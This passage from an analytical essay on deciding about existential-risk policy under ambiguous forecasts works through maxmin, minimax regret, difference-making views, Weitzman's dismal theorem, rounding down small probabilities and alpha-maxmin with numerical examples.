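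Ngo objects that if this reasoning defeats best guesses about the far future, it might defeat everyday ones too. DiGiovanni holds that it applies once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the details. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, doubts that anyone can say where that point is. We can in the simple example, where the choice of q does not affect the decision on a programme that costs less than 0.475% or more than 2.975% of the loss. For the total consequences of a policy, Buhler's doubt seems well founded.

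The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr gives a more modest defence of precise Bayesianism. She argues that indeterminate evidence makes it indeterminate what one's credences should be, but that those credences can still always be precise. On this view, an analyst could reasonably pick 50% for q without showing that 40% is a mistake.

### Between averaging and suspending judgment

The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument in August 2026. According to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), it drew 76 essays, and the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their response is limited evidence of the argument's strength. Two of the winning essays are relevant to how much one can decide without choosing q.

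Elliott Thornley's essay discusses options that are not the best on any distribution in the set. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units and a full programme that halves the risk costs 1. A smaller programme costs 0.6 and cuts the risk by a quarter. Doing nothing is best if the risk is below 2%, and the full programme is best if it is above 2%, so the smaller programme is never best. Tossing a coin to choose between doing nothing and the full programme also cuts the risk by a quarter on average, at an expected cost of 0.5. The coin toss beats the smaller programme whatever the risk is, so this comparison doesn't require choosing a contaminant.

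Jesse Clifton, another judge, accepts that this could eliminate many strategies in theory, but he doubts that we can recognise such options in practice. He also gives little weight to the fact that an option ranks first under one distribution, since it may look terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no rule. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Doing nothing has an expected loss between 0.95 and 5.95, and the full programme between 1.475 and 3.975. The midpoints are 3.45 and 2.725 and the half-widths 2.5 and 1.25, so the formula favours the programme by 0.725/3.75 ≈ 0.19. The midpoint for doing nothing is the expected loss under a contaminant that puts the risk at 50%, so the formula favours the same option as averaging does, and dividing by the half-widths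 shows how weak the preference is. Clifton objects that the formula violates independence, which he calls "pretty bad" for a measure of which option has better consequences, and that the ends of real ranges are too fuzzy for the calculation.

### What each side has to accept

Precise and imprecise Bayesians generally behave alike once they have plenty of evidence, according to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. The choice between them matters for existential risk because there will never be a long record of extinctions to learn from.

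Reasonable people may disagree with an averager's choice of q. Averagers can reduce this problem by working backwards from the decision to the value of q that would change it, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. A programme that halves the risk and costs 1% of the loss is worth funding if the averaged probability is above 2%, which requires q to be above 21%. Judging whether catastrophe would be more than 21% likely if the pool failed is easier than defending a figure of 50%, and analysts who disagree about q may still agree on whether it exceeds 21%.

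Maxmin users avoid naming q, but in this example they act as if it were 100%, which is just as definite as 50%. They also have to accept that a programme's merits can depend on disasters it doesn't affect. That remains a drawback even though q is arbitrary, but someone who values protection against the worst case for its own sake may accept it.

Applying maximality to the unrestricted class avoids both problems, but gives no answer about the programme if it costs between 0.475% and 2.975% of the loss. Governments would still have to decide on programmes in that range on other grounds.

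## Whether a near-certain forecast of catastrophe takes over the choice

The averaging examples assumed that a programme halves the risk under every forecast, so a gloomier forecast always made the programme look more valuable. That no longer holds if Q includes a forecast that the risk is 99% whatever anyone does. Such a forecast affects a maxmin decision very differently from a 99% forecast under which people can still prevent the catastrophe.

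### Refusing a risky technology

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. The technology brings a gain b if it is safe and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe, while refusing it brings 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, allowing the technology has an expected utility of (1 − p)b − pL. This is above zero when

b/L > p/(1 − p).

At the pooled estimate of 1%, allowing the technology is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 of the loss. The expected utility of allowing it falls as the risk p rises, so its minimum over the contamination class is at the upper probability. With ε = 5% and the unrestricted class, a maxmin user therefore acts as if the risk were 5.95%, and the gain must be more than 0.0595/0.9405 = 0.0633 of the loss.

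| Forecasts in Q | Upper probability | Gain needed, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (pool alone) | 1% | 0.0101 |
| Up to 6% | 1.25% | 0.0127 |
| Up to 99% | 5.9% | 0.0627 |
| Any | 5.95% | 0.0633 |

As before, a single forecaster at 99% has nearly the same effect as the unrestricted class, and the pooled estimate matters much less. If the pooled estimate fell tenfold, to 0.1%, an expected utility maximiser would require a tenth of the previous gain. A maxmin user with an unrestricted Q would still require a gain of 0.0537 times the loss.

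The maxmin rule is much less strict than looking only at the worst outcome, which would mean refusing the technology however large b is, because allowing it could bring −L and refusing it never brings less than 0. A maxmin user allows a technology whose gain is a tenth of the loss, and would refuse it only if ε were above about 8.2%. As long as L is finite, ε limits how much caution the near-certain forecast can add.

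All of this assumes that refusal is safe, which is doubtful if other countries would build the technology anyway. Suppose there is also a state in which the catastrophe happens whatever this government decides, and the pool gives that state no probability. An unrestricted contaminant can now put all its weight there. With L = 1000, the lowest expected utilities are:

- refusing: −0.05 × 1000 = −50
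- allowing: 0.95 × (0.99b − 10) − 50

The −50 appears in both lines, so the government allows the technology if 0.99b is above 10. The required ratio is again 0.0101, and the extra caution has disappeared. Including a forecast of unavoidable catastrophe in Q to make policy safer therefore has the opposite effect.

### Funding a programme that lowers the risk

The same cancellation matters more for safety programmes. Let c be the cost of a programme and let the loss from a catastrophe be 1000, in the same units. Four states cover every effect the programme could have.

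| State | Pooled probability | Loss without the programme | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed anyway | 0.6% | 1000 | 1000 + c |
| Doomed unless funded | 0.4% | 1000 | c |
| Safe anyway | 99% | 0 | c |
| Doomed only if funded | 0% | 0 | 1000 + c |

Under the pool, the expected loss is 10 without the programme and 6 + c with it, so the programme is worth funding up to a break-even cost of 4.0. Under maxmin with an unrestricted Q and ε = 5%, the highest expected losses are:

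- without the programme: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1000 = 59.5
- with the programme: 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 1000 + c = 55.7 + c

The unrestricted class includes forecasts of certain catastrophe, but they don't make the programme look more urgent. The break-even cost is 59.5 − 55.7 = 3.8, slightly below the pool's figure. Catastrophe is the worst outcome of both options, so Nishimura and Ozaki's formula adds 50 to both losses. The 50 cancels, leaving 95% of the pooled benefit.

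The result is very different if Q contains only a 99% forecast on which the programme still prevents 40% of the risk, the same share as under the pool. The expected loss without the programme is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 990 = 59. Funding lowers it by 40%, to 35.4 plus the cost, so the break-even cost is 23.6. Of that, 19.8 comes from a forecast with only 5% of the weight. The contaminant contributes more than the pool whenever ε is above 1%. (Since Q contains a single distribution, someone who averages would also arrive at 23.6.)

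Adding a second 99% forecast to Q, this time of unavoidable catastrophe, leaves the highest expected loss without the programme at 59 but raises the highest expected loss with it to 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 990 + c = 55.2 + c. The break-even cost returns to 3.8.

A lower forecast of unavoidable risk reduces the break-even cost by less. A forecast of 50% has no effect, because the first forecast puts the risk at 59.4% even with the programme and so still gives the highest loss with or without funding. Above 59.4%, each percentage point of unavoidable risk lowers the break-even cost by 0.5, down to 3.8 at 99%.

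Averaging is less sensitive to the fatalist than maxmin is. If the two 99% forecasts get equal weight within ε, the break-even cost is 3.8 + 19.8/2 = 13.7, and if the fatalist gets only a hundredth of ε, it is 3.8 + 0.99 × 19.8 ≈ 23.4. Under maxmin it is 3.8 in both cases, because the members of Q have no weights.

A programme can make no difference either because humanity would have survived without it or because it isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. If the contaminants allow only the first reason, their probability is divided between "doomed unless funded" and "safe anyway". The highest expected loss is still 59.5 without the programme but only 5.7 + c with it, so the break-even cost is 53.8. If they allow only the second reason, their probability is divided between "doomed anyway" and "doomed unless funded", and the break-even cost is 3.8.

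Maxmin therefore strongly favours a programme that would certainly work if it were needed, but not one that might fail, even if it is certainly needed. Most real proposals have some risk of failing, because nobody can promise that a treaty or a research programme would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. An analyst who leaves "doomed anyway" out of Q should therefore have a reason.

### Counting regret instead of loss

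It seems odd to ignore the good that the programme could do in other cases just because humanity might be doomed anyway. The minimax regret rule avoids this. An option's regret in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss available in that state, and one chooses the option with the lowest maximum expected regret over the class.

Funding brings a regret of c if humanity is doomed or safe anyway, and none if the programme averts the catastrophe. Not funding brings a regret of 1000 − c in the state "doomed unless funded" and none elsewhere. If the programme can't backfire, the highest expected regrets with ε = 5% are:

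- funding: 0.95 × 0.996c + 0.05c = 0.9962c
- not funding: 0.95 × 0.004 × (1000 − c) + 0.05 × (1000 − c) = 53.8 − 0.0538c

These are equal when 1.05c = 53.8, so the break-even cost is 51.2. A forecast of unavoidable catastrophe no longer hides the benefit, because failing to prevent it adds no regret.

The figure falls sharply if the programme can backfire. Funding then has a regret of 1000 + c in the state "doomed only if funded", which adds 50 to its highest expected regret. The break-even condition becomes 1.05c = 3.8, so the programme is worth funding only up to a cost of 3.6. The pool assigns backfire zero probability, so the drop comes entirely from what the analyst allows in Q.

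Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the programme costs 20 and can't backfire. The highest expected regret is 19.9 for funding it and 52.7 for doing nothing, so one funds it. Now add a second programme, which costs 200 and averts exactly the catastrophes that the first can't, and suppose there is money for only one. The highest expected regrets are now 57.3 for doing nothing, 64.5 for the first programme and 251.6 for the second. One therefore does nothing, although the only change was adding an option that nobody would choose. Under maxmin, adding an option never changes the ranking of the others.

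### Ambiguity about the difference one makes

Another way to stop the shared worst outcome from cancelling is to score each option by how much it improves on doing nothing. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses Ellsberg's urns to distinguish this from ordinary ambiguity aversion. A person will already receive $100 if a ball from the ambiguous urn is red. They may add a $100 bet on black, drawn either from the known urn or from the ambiguous one.

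Under maxmin with ε = 5%, the extra bet is again worth $50 on the known urn and $47.50 on the ambiguous one, so someone averse to ambiguity about their own contribution chooses the known urn. Someone averse to ambiguity about the final outcome chooses the ambiguous urn, because taking black from it guarantees $100 in total, while the lowest expected total with the known urn is $97.50.

In the four-state example, doing nothing always makes a difference of 0. If the programme can't backfire, the lowest expected difference from funding it is 0.95 × (4 − c) − 0.05c = 3.8 − c, so the break-even cost is again 3.8. If it can backfire, an unrestricted contaminant lowers this by a further 50, to −46.2 − c. This is negative even if the programme is free, so nothing gets funded.

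An ε well below 5% gives the same result. A free programme that lowers the risk by r under the pool fails this test whenever ε is above r/(1 + r), which is about 0.4% here. Greaves and MacAskill suggest one in 100,000 as a lower bound on the chance that a billion dollars of careful spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. At that figure, the spending would fail the test once ε exceeded about one in 100,000.

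Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that aversion to ambiguity in one's own contribution conflicts with benevolence, because people who share it can reliably produce a worse result together. In their example, two people each choose between a known urn and an ambiguous one. One person wins if a black ball is drawn, and the other wins if a red ball is drawn. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the ambiguous urn saves slightly more. If both choose the ambiguous urn, exactly one of them wins, so the larger number is certain. But with 5% contamination and 10.5 lives saved by a win on the ambiguous urn, each would value that bet at 0.475 × 10.5 ≈ 4.99 lives and the known one at 5. Both would choose the known urn, and together they would save 10 lives instead of 10.5.

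This is a good objection if the aim is to make the world better. The paper doesn't claim that such preferences are always wrong, since a person may also want their own life to be meaningful, but it suggests that this motive is often mistaken for benevolence. It also questions whether "doing nothing" is always clear enough to serve as the baseline.

The baseline also causes a practical problem. Suppose the government already funds the programme, so continuing is the default. With backfire still possible, stopping has a lowest expected difference of c − 53.8. The government should then stop only if the programme costs more than 53.8, whereas a government that hadn't started should refuse the programme even if it were free. The forum post *Better difference-making views* objects to risk aversion about one's own contribution partly for this reason. It argues that backfire risks and unpredictable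 side effects could push someone with this aversion towards inaction or towards keeping their existing plans, and that some of the same arguments apply to ambiguity aversion.

One repair in the post, designed for risk aversion, measures the difference in both directions and subtracts one result from the other. Applied to the lowest expected differences here, it makes the programme worth funding up to 28.8 if the programme can't backfire and up to 3.8 if it can. Minimax regret gives the same two figures if one calculates regret from each distribution's expected losses instead of state by state. The repair is less biased against action, but the possibility of backfire still removes most of the programme's value.

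The table shows the results for ε = 5%. In the two rows that limit Q to named forecasts, the last column adds a forecast with a 99% probability that the programme itself causes the catastrophe.

| Rule | Forecasts in Q | Break-even cost, no backfire | Break-even cost, backfire possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maxmin | Any | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Maxmin | 99%, with 40% preventable | 23.6 | 3.8 |
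| Maxmin | That forecast and 99% unavoidable | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Minimax regret, state by state | Any | 51.2 | 3.6 |
| Lowest difference made | Any | 3.8 | Nothing funded |
| Difference measured both ways | Any | 28.8 | 3.8 |

The near-certain forecast raises the break-even cost far above the pool's figure only if the programme can't backfire. Under maxmin, this also requires the set Q to exclude similarly pessimistic forecasts in which the programme fails.

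### Does ambiguity weaken the case for reducing existential risk?

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. One objection is that an ambiguity-averse donor should prefer antimalarial bednets, because their benefits are fairly well measured while those of preventing extinction are highly uncertain.

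They reply that this assumes aversion to ambiguity about one's own contribution, and that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes. The risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, with estimates in the sources they cite running from about 1% to 50%. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would make it more so. (They also hold that ambiguity aversion is irrational, but they add nothing to that debate.)

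The four-state example supports their reply. With an unrestricted Q, the risk of catastrophe runs from 0.95% to 5.95% without the programme and from 0.57% to 5.57% with it. Both ranges are five points wide, so the programme lowers the risk without adding ambiguity. If backfire is possible, however, the reduction in risk attributable to the programme runs from −4.62 to 5.38 percentage points, so the programme can look very bad on this measure even though it looks harmless on the first.

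Their reply does not show that ambiguity aversion *favours* reducing existential risk, which would require a class in which the programme narrows the range of risk estimates. With the pool and the preventable 99% forecast as the only alternatives, funding narrows the range from 1%–5.9% to 0.6%–3.54%, which is why the break-even cost rises to 23.6. With an unrestricted Q, the programme keeps 95% of its pooled benefit, a reduction that would hardly threaten strong longtermism if the far-future benefits were already many times larger than the near-term ones.

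Greaves and MacAskill also consider maximality, under which an option must be better on every distribution in the set. They don't think any reasonable set contains a distribution on which spending on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that no single reasonable estimate is that low. A contamination class gives some protection against such a low estimate, because every member retains at least 95% of the pooled benefit, but only if the programme can't backfire.

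Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, reaches a less favourable result. She compares three programmes that are equally good on average:

- "existential insurance", which lowers the chance of a terrible event
- an "existential lottery ticket", which raises the chance of a wonderful one
- a "steady increase" programme, which does a small amount of good for certain, such as distributing bednets

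In her example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, the ordinary case 0 and the wonderful event 100. Each programme adds one unit of expected utility, but the insurance might lower the chance of the terrible event by anywhere from zero to two percentage points. An ambiguity-averse donor therefore prefers the steady programme, and is indifferent between the insurance and the lottery ticket if their effects are equally ambiguous.

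Two assumptions produce this result. Buchak fixes the chance of the terrible event in advance, so the insurance has no existing ambiguity to reduce, and ambiguity about the outcome is the same as ambiguity about the difference the insurance makes. She also assumes that the insurance can't do harm, so a cautious donor values it less but never has to reject it if it is free. She accepts elsewhere in the article that an ambiguity-averse donor may favour a charity that hedges against ambiguity already in the world. Her result is therefore compatible with the 23.6 in the table, where the size of the original risk is uncertain.

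Fixing the chance of catastrophe also makes the steady programme look more certain than it is. Bednets do little good if everyone dies soon afterwards. Suppose a donor could fund bednets instead of the safety programme, and the bednets bring a gain g only if there is no catastrophe. Under the pool, the bednets are better if 0.99g is above 4, so g must be above 4.04. Under maxmin with an unrestricted Q, their highest expected loss is 0.95 × (10 − 0.99g) + 50, against 0.95 × 6 + 50 for the safety programme. The 50 cancels again, so the bednets still need a gain above 4.04 and contamination doesn't affect the comparison. The earlier drop from 4.0 to 3.8 came from treating c as a cost that people bear even if the world ends.

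Buchak distinguishes ambiguity from risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes when the probabilities are known. One version of risk-avoidance squares the probability of reaching each level of utility. If the terrible and wonderful events each have a 2% chance, a donor who uses this version values Buchak's three programmes at 1.97 for the insurance, 1.00 for the steady programme and 0.05 for the lottery ticket, and so ranks the insurance first.

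Ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect, and the two can nearly cancel out. If the insurance lowers the chance of the terrible event by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, a donor who squares probabilities and considers only the lower figure values it at 0.98, almost the same as the steady programme. So we can't predict whether someone will fund existential risk reduction just from knowing that they are "cautious".

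In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves similarly distinguishes wanting to be confident of making some difference from what people normally mean by risk aversion. She says someone who wants that confidence shouldn't work on preventing extinction, since one person's contribution is very unlikely to determine the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion about how the world goes tends to strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes. But extreme caution can reverse this result. Buchak notes that someone who looks only at the worst outcome, as when ε is 100%, could prefer a small benefit in every state to insurance that merely lowers the chance of disaster, because disaster, the shared worst outcome, remains possible either way.

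The examples so far have treated catastrophe as the worst possible outcome. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* questions whether concern for the long-run future must favour survival, though its author remains agnostic. If, on the preventable 99% forecast, everyone the programme saves went on to a future twice as bad as extinction, with a loss of 2000, the forecast's contribution to the break-even cost would change from +19.8 to −19.8, and the total would fall from 23.6 to −16.0. A maxmin user would then reject the programme even if it were free, although the pooled estimate would still favour it.

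## What happens when the loss has no limit

Extinction would be a greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive if one also counts the people who would have lived later. On some views, that makes the loss billions of times larger than any gain from a new technology. A critic of contamination might say that a loss this large settles the choice whatever the forecasters estimate. Under maxmin with an unrestricted class, catastrophe always gets a weight of at least ε, so if the loss L keeps growing while the gain b stays fixed, εL eventually exceeds b, however small ε is.

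The arithmetic is right, but it applies to ordinary expected utility too. The threshold for refusing a technology implies that one allows it only if the loss is less than (1 − p)/p times the gain. The table gives that limit for the running example and for a case in which the pooled probability of catastrophe is extremely low.

| Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the gain | Pool 1%, ε = 5% | Pool one in a billion, ε = 1% |
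|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under the pool | 99 | about 1 billion |
| Averaging with a 50% contaminant | 28 | 199 |
| Maxmin, unrestricted class | 15.8 | 99 |

In the running example, contamination lowers the largest acceptable loss about sixfold, from 99 to 15.8 times the gain. Between those limits, the risk is acceptable under the pool but not under maxmin. Above 99 times the gain, it is acceptable under neither. Someone who dislikes this result should object to multiplying probabilities by enormous losses, which an expected utility maximiser also does.

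The second column is different. Suppose the loss is a million times the gain. Under the pool, the expected loss is a thousandth of the gain, so one allows the technology. Under maxmin, it is about 10,000 times the gain, so one refuses, and ε would have to be below about one in a million for maxmin to allow it. If the pool gave catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, expected utility would never lead to refusal, but maxmin with any positive ε would lead to refusal once the loss was large enough. So contamination creates a new kind of verdict only where the pool gives catastrophe zero or negligible probability.

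Even there, the new verdict doesn't require maxmin. Someone who averages with a 50% contaminant also refuses because, as Ord and colleagues argued about colliders, doubt about a report can outweigh the tiny risk given in it. But the averager's answer depends on the contaminant. With a one in a thousand contaminant, the acceptable loss is about 100,000 times the gain, so the averager still refuses. With a one in a million contaminant, the acceptable loss rises to about 91 million times the gain, and the averager allows the technology.

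If the loss from catastrophe is infinite rather than just very large, any option that leaves some chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of minus infinity. If Q includes a forecast that catastrophe is unavoidable, this is true of every option, so maxmin can't rank them.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found that expected utility alone can produce this sort of breakdown. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the present with a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is 1 and future consumption C is uncertain. The question is how much consumption people today would give up, per unit, for a small and certain addition to future consumption. The answer is

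E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)],

where β discounts the future and η measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people get poorer. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.

People have only n observations from which to estimate s, the unknown spread of ln C. Weitzman gives s a prior proportional to s^(−k). Even if ln C follows a bell curve for each value of s, averaging over s produces a distribution with a *fat tail*, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Here it falls roughly as |ln C| to the power −(n + k).

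Suppose n + k = 30, η = 2, and the whole tail follows that power. A fall to a hundredth of today's consumption is then about a billion times less likely than a fall to a tenth, while an extra unit of consumption is worth only 100 times more, so the worse outcome contributes much less to E[M]. But a fall to 10⁻¹¹ is only about 17 times less likely than a fall to 10⁻¹⁰, and an extra unit is still worth 100 times more. From about 10⁻⁷ downwards, each further tenfold fall contributes more than the last, so the total is infinite. More evidence lowers this turning point, to about 10⁻²² when n + k = 100, but the total is still infinite.

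Nobody could live on a ten-millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman adds a floor below which people die. He derives it from the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its end, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. With η = 2, a rate of 100 times annual consumption per head puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, and a rate of 1,000 puts it at 0.1%. The "dismal theorem" is that, for any n and k, E[M] grows without limit as this rate does, so no finite amount of data makes E[M] independent of how bad one thinks the end of civilisation would be.

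For illustration, Weitzman guessed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called such figures "wildly uncertain". He thought his result might make it unnecessary to add ambiguity aversion to expected utility, since uncertainty about the spread already justifies great caution. That agrees with the first column of the table, where the pool alone leads to refusal once the loss is large enough.

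### Can one cap the loss?

According to *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013), Horowitz and Lange and, separately, Karp replied in 2009 by pointing out that E[M] is only the value of the *first* small addition to future consumption. If that value is infinite, people should save something for the future, but the best amount to save can still be moderate.

Millner thinks this reply assumes too much, because it requires a way to transfer consumption to the future with certainty. In climate policy, disaster remains possible whatever people spend. His condition for welfare to stay finite is that g exceeds 1 + γ(η − 1), where the probability of warming by T degrees falls as T^(−g), consumption falls as T^(−γ), and η measures risk aversion. With g = 2 and the damage exponent γ = 2 from a standard climate model, η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's own later estimate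 of γ, about 6.7, η must be below 1.15, so moderate risk aversion is enough to make the expected loss unlimited again.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Weitzman replied that year in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Nordhaus also pointed out that people don't seem willing to pay much to avoid catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, which suggests a cap on what they would pay to avoid a climate disaster. Millner objects that small groups make these spending decisions and probably don't include the most risk-averse people. He shows that when everyone faces the same risk, adding up individual utilities can give an unlimited social loss even if each person's loss is limited.

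In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2011) notes that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has no limit, fat tails imply that society should give up nearly all of its GDP to cut emissions. He shows that this conclusion disappears once that value is limited, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman had already objected in his original paper that such limits only replace infinity with a large number that depends on a parameter nobody understands. In the same 2011 journal symposium as Pindyck's paper, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to their technical form.

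Millner finds a limit on utility itself more convincing. He cites a theorem by Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded, then for any strict preference between two options there is some probability so small that changes to less likely events can't reverse it. He concludes that the dismal theorem is no longer a problem for choosing policies. But Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't determine how small that probability is. In the one-in-a-billion case, with a loss of a million times the gain, the probability was about one in a million. As the bound rises a thousandfold, even smaller values of ε can reverse the pool's verdict, until the pool itself favours refusal. If the loss is bounded, a small enough ε can be harmless, but whether a particular ε is harmless depends on the bound.

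Someone still has to decide how bad extinction is. Millner points out that these models treat a world without people as if it were a world of people consuming nothing, though the two are different. He prefers to value lives by how far they exceed a fixed level of wellbeing, which makes catastrophes count for less than in Weitzman's model.

### The case for planning for the worst

Some people think the right response to this kind of ignorance is to focus on the worst case. Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, treated widely divergent experts as a case of "pure uncertainty", in which the decision-maker has no basis for weighting them. They applied this approach to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. As Athanassoglou and Bosetti describe it, one stylised expert expected moderate damage from warming and the other catastrophic damage. Woodward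 and Bishop argued that a rational planner should maximise the worst-case payoff, and so follow the emissions path that is best if the pessimist is right. The possibility of learning the truth later strengthened the case for cutting emissions hard from the start.

Worst-case reasoning is a reasonable way to choose if one can't say which expert is more likely to be right. It is also much stronger than contamination with a small ε. Suppose the best cut in emissions is 10% on the moderate forecast and 40% on the catastrophic one, that the benefits rise in proportion to the cut and the costs with its square, and that the catastrophic forecast predicts a worse result at every level of cuts. Worst-case reasoning then leads to the 40% cut. Maxmin with the moderate forecast as the pool and a weight of up to 5% on the catastrophic one leads to a cut of 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%.

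Woodward and Bishop rely on a 1972 result by Arrow and Hurwicz that rational decision rules under pure uncertainty depend only on the best and worst outcomes. That result alone doesn't justify planning for the worst, which also requires pessimism.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which that pessimism is justified, adapting them from John Rawls. He defended worst-case reasoning as a core version of the precautionary principle, which roughly holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. It applies when:

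- decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, or have reason to discount heavily those they have
- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept
- the outcomes they consider are realistic

These conditions answer the objection that worst-case reasoning would forbid crossing the road. They also require that refusing to build the technology guarantee an acceptable minimum outcome, which it doesn't if other countries would build it anyway.

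In the technology example, the second and third conditions amount to a small b and a large L. Maximizing expected utility with a pooled risk of 1% then usually leads to refusal as well. Worst-case reasoning changes the decision mainly when the pooled risk is close to zero, and the decision then depends almost entirely on whether the catastrophe is realistic. A defender can answer that, under the first condition, no pool is worth consulting. That may be true for some unprecedented technologies, but it is hard to reconcile with giving the pool 95% of the weight.

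### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

One way to limit the influence of large losses is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two reasons for doing this. Someone might think that small chances don't matter even when they are known exactly, like the chance of a long run of tails from a fair coin. Or they might think that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another, or from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is too coarse to show whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 cm wide. With a strange new technology, for example, the evidence may not be enough to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in ten billion.

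The first version has trouble with combined effects. Suppose a billion people could each fire a missile at an asteroid, and each missile has an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, although together they would have about a 63% chance of saving the world. Donations raise the same difficulty. If a billion dollars has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and smaller sums help in proportion, a $1,000 donation has a one in 100 billion chance, which every donor could round to zero.

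Rethink Priorities defends the second version. That version makes the cut-off less arbitrary, since the quality of the evidence helps to set it, and it explains why someone who normally maximises expected utility would stop at that point. Rethink Priorities admits that how coarse the evidence has to be is still somewhat arbitrary. Weitzman would reject the whole approach, because he thinks it wrong to set probabilities to zero just because they are small and imprecise.

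Rounding small probabilities down to zero also gives limited protection against contamination. In the one-in-a-billion case, rounding the pool's figure to zero would still leave the contaminated probability as high as 1%, far above any cut-off of this kind. With an unrestricted class, rounding would work only if ε itself were below the cut-off. A precise Bayesian can round down in more cases, because a tiny q can keep the total below the cut-off even if ε is fairly large, as in the collider example.

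The post's hardest case closely resembles the choice about a dangerous technology. If the only unlikely outcome is a catastrophe, and its probability could be anywhere from zero to some small number, rounding down "seems reckless". Rethink Priorities suggests that one may instead act on a higher probability from that range, because underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it. Acting on the highest probability in the range gives the same answer as maxmin.

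Rounding down seems easier to justify when the unlikely outcomes include both good and bad ones. For example, a missile meant to deflect an asteroid might prevent an impact, but someone who wants the asteroid to hit might steal it. The decision would otherwise depend on tiny differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate. Rounding down is much harder to justify when the only unlikely outcome anyone has identified is disaster.

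### Giving weight to the best outcome as well

Another response is to moderate the pessimism with Athanassoglou and Bosetti's rule, known as alpha-maxmin, in which α is the weight on the worst case. Applied to the unrestricted contamination class, it scores each option as

(1 − ε) × (pooled expected utility) + ε × [α × (worst utility) + (1 − α) × (best utility)].

Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant gave axioms for this formula in 2007. They called the weights behind it *neo-additive capacities*, short for "non-extreme-outcome-additive", because the weights add up like ordinary probabilities except at the best and worst outcomes. With α = 1, the formula is Nishimura and Ozaki's.

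The rule helps only a little as the loss grows, because a large enough loss still leads to refusal. If the technology can bring only a gain of b or a loss of L, the probability of catastrophe under the rule is (1 − ε)p0 + εα, the same as from averaging with a contaminant equal to α. With α at 50%, the middle row of the table applies, and the largest acceptable loss in the running example rises from 15.8 to 28 times the gain.

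It also creates the opposite problem. Suppose the technology might bring an enormous gain G, such as a flourishing civilisation that lasts for billions of years, and the pool gives this no probability at all. Maxmin ignores G, but alpha-maxmin gives it a weight of ε(1 − α). With a 1% pool, ε = 5% and b too small to matter, one allows the technology if

0.05 × (1 − α) × G > (0.0095 + 0.05α) × L.

G has to be about 1.4 times L when α is 50%, about 11 times L when α is 90%, and about 118 times L when α is 99%. If G can grow without limit while L stays fixed, even someone who gives 99% of the weight to the worst case will eventually allow a technology that they would refuse based on the pooled forecast alone. Bounding utility limits both extremes, but the choice may then depend on whether the bound is higher for the best future or for the worst.

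## What evidence could fix the size of ε

All of these rules need a value for ε, and the value matters a great deal when the contamination class is unrestricted. If the pooled estimate is 1%, raising ε from 1% to 10% raises the upper probability from 0.99% + 1% = 1.99% to 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. A maxmin user deciding whether to allow the risky technology would want a gain of about 2% of the loss in the first case and about 12% in the second. Two reasonable analysts could easily differ that much about ε, so they would need evidence to settle it.

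### Numbers taken from the pool itself

An analyst who trims the pool already has a candidate for ε, since dropping forecasters with a combined weight w reverses a contamination of size ε = w. But w only measures how much the analyst cut and contains no information about extinction. Cutting the top and bottom 5% of forecasts gives ε = 10% whether the people in the tails disagree with the rest by a factor of two or a factor of a thousand. The weight w is more useful as a consistency check, since an analyst who thinks the dropped forecasters are as well informed as the others shouldn't choose an ε below w.

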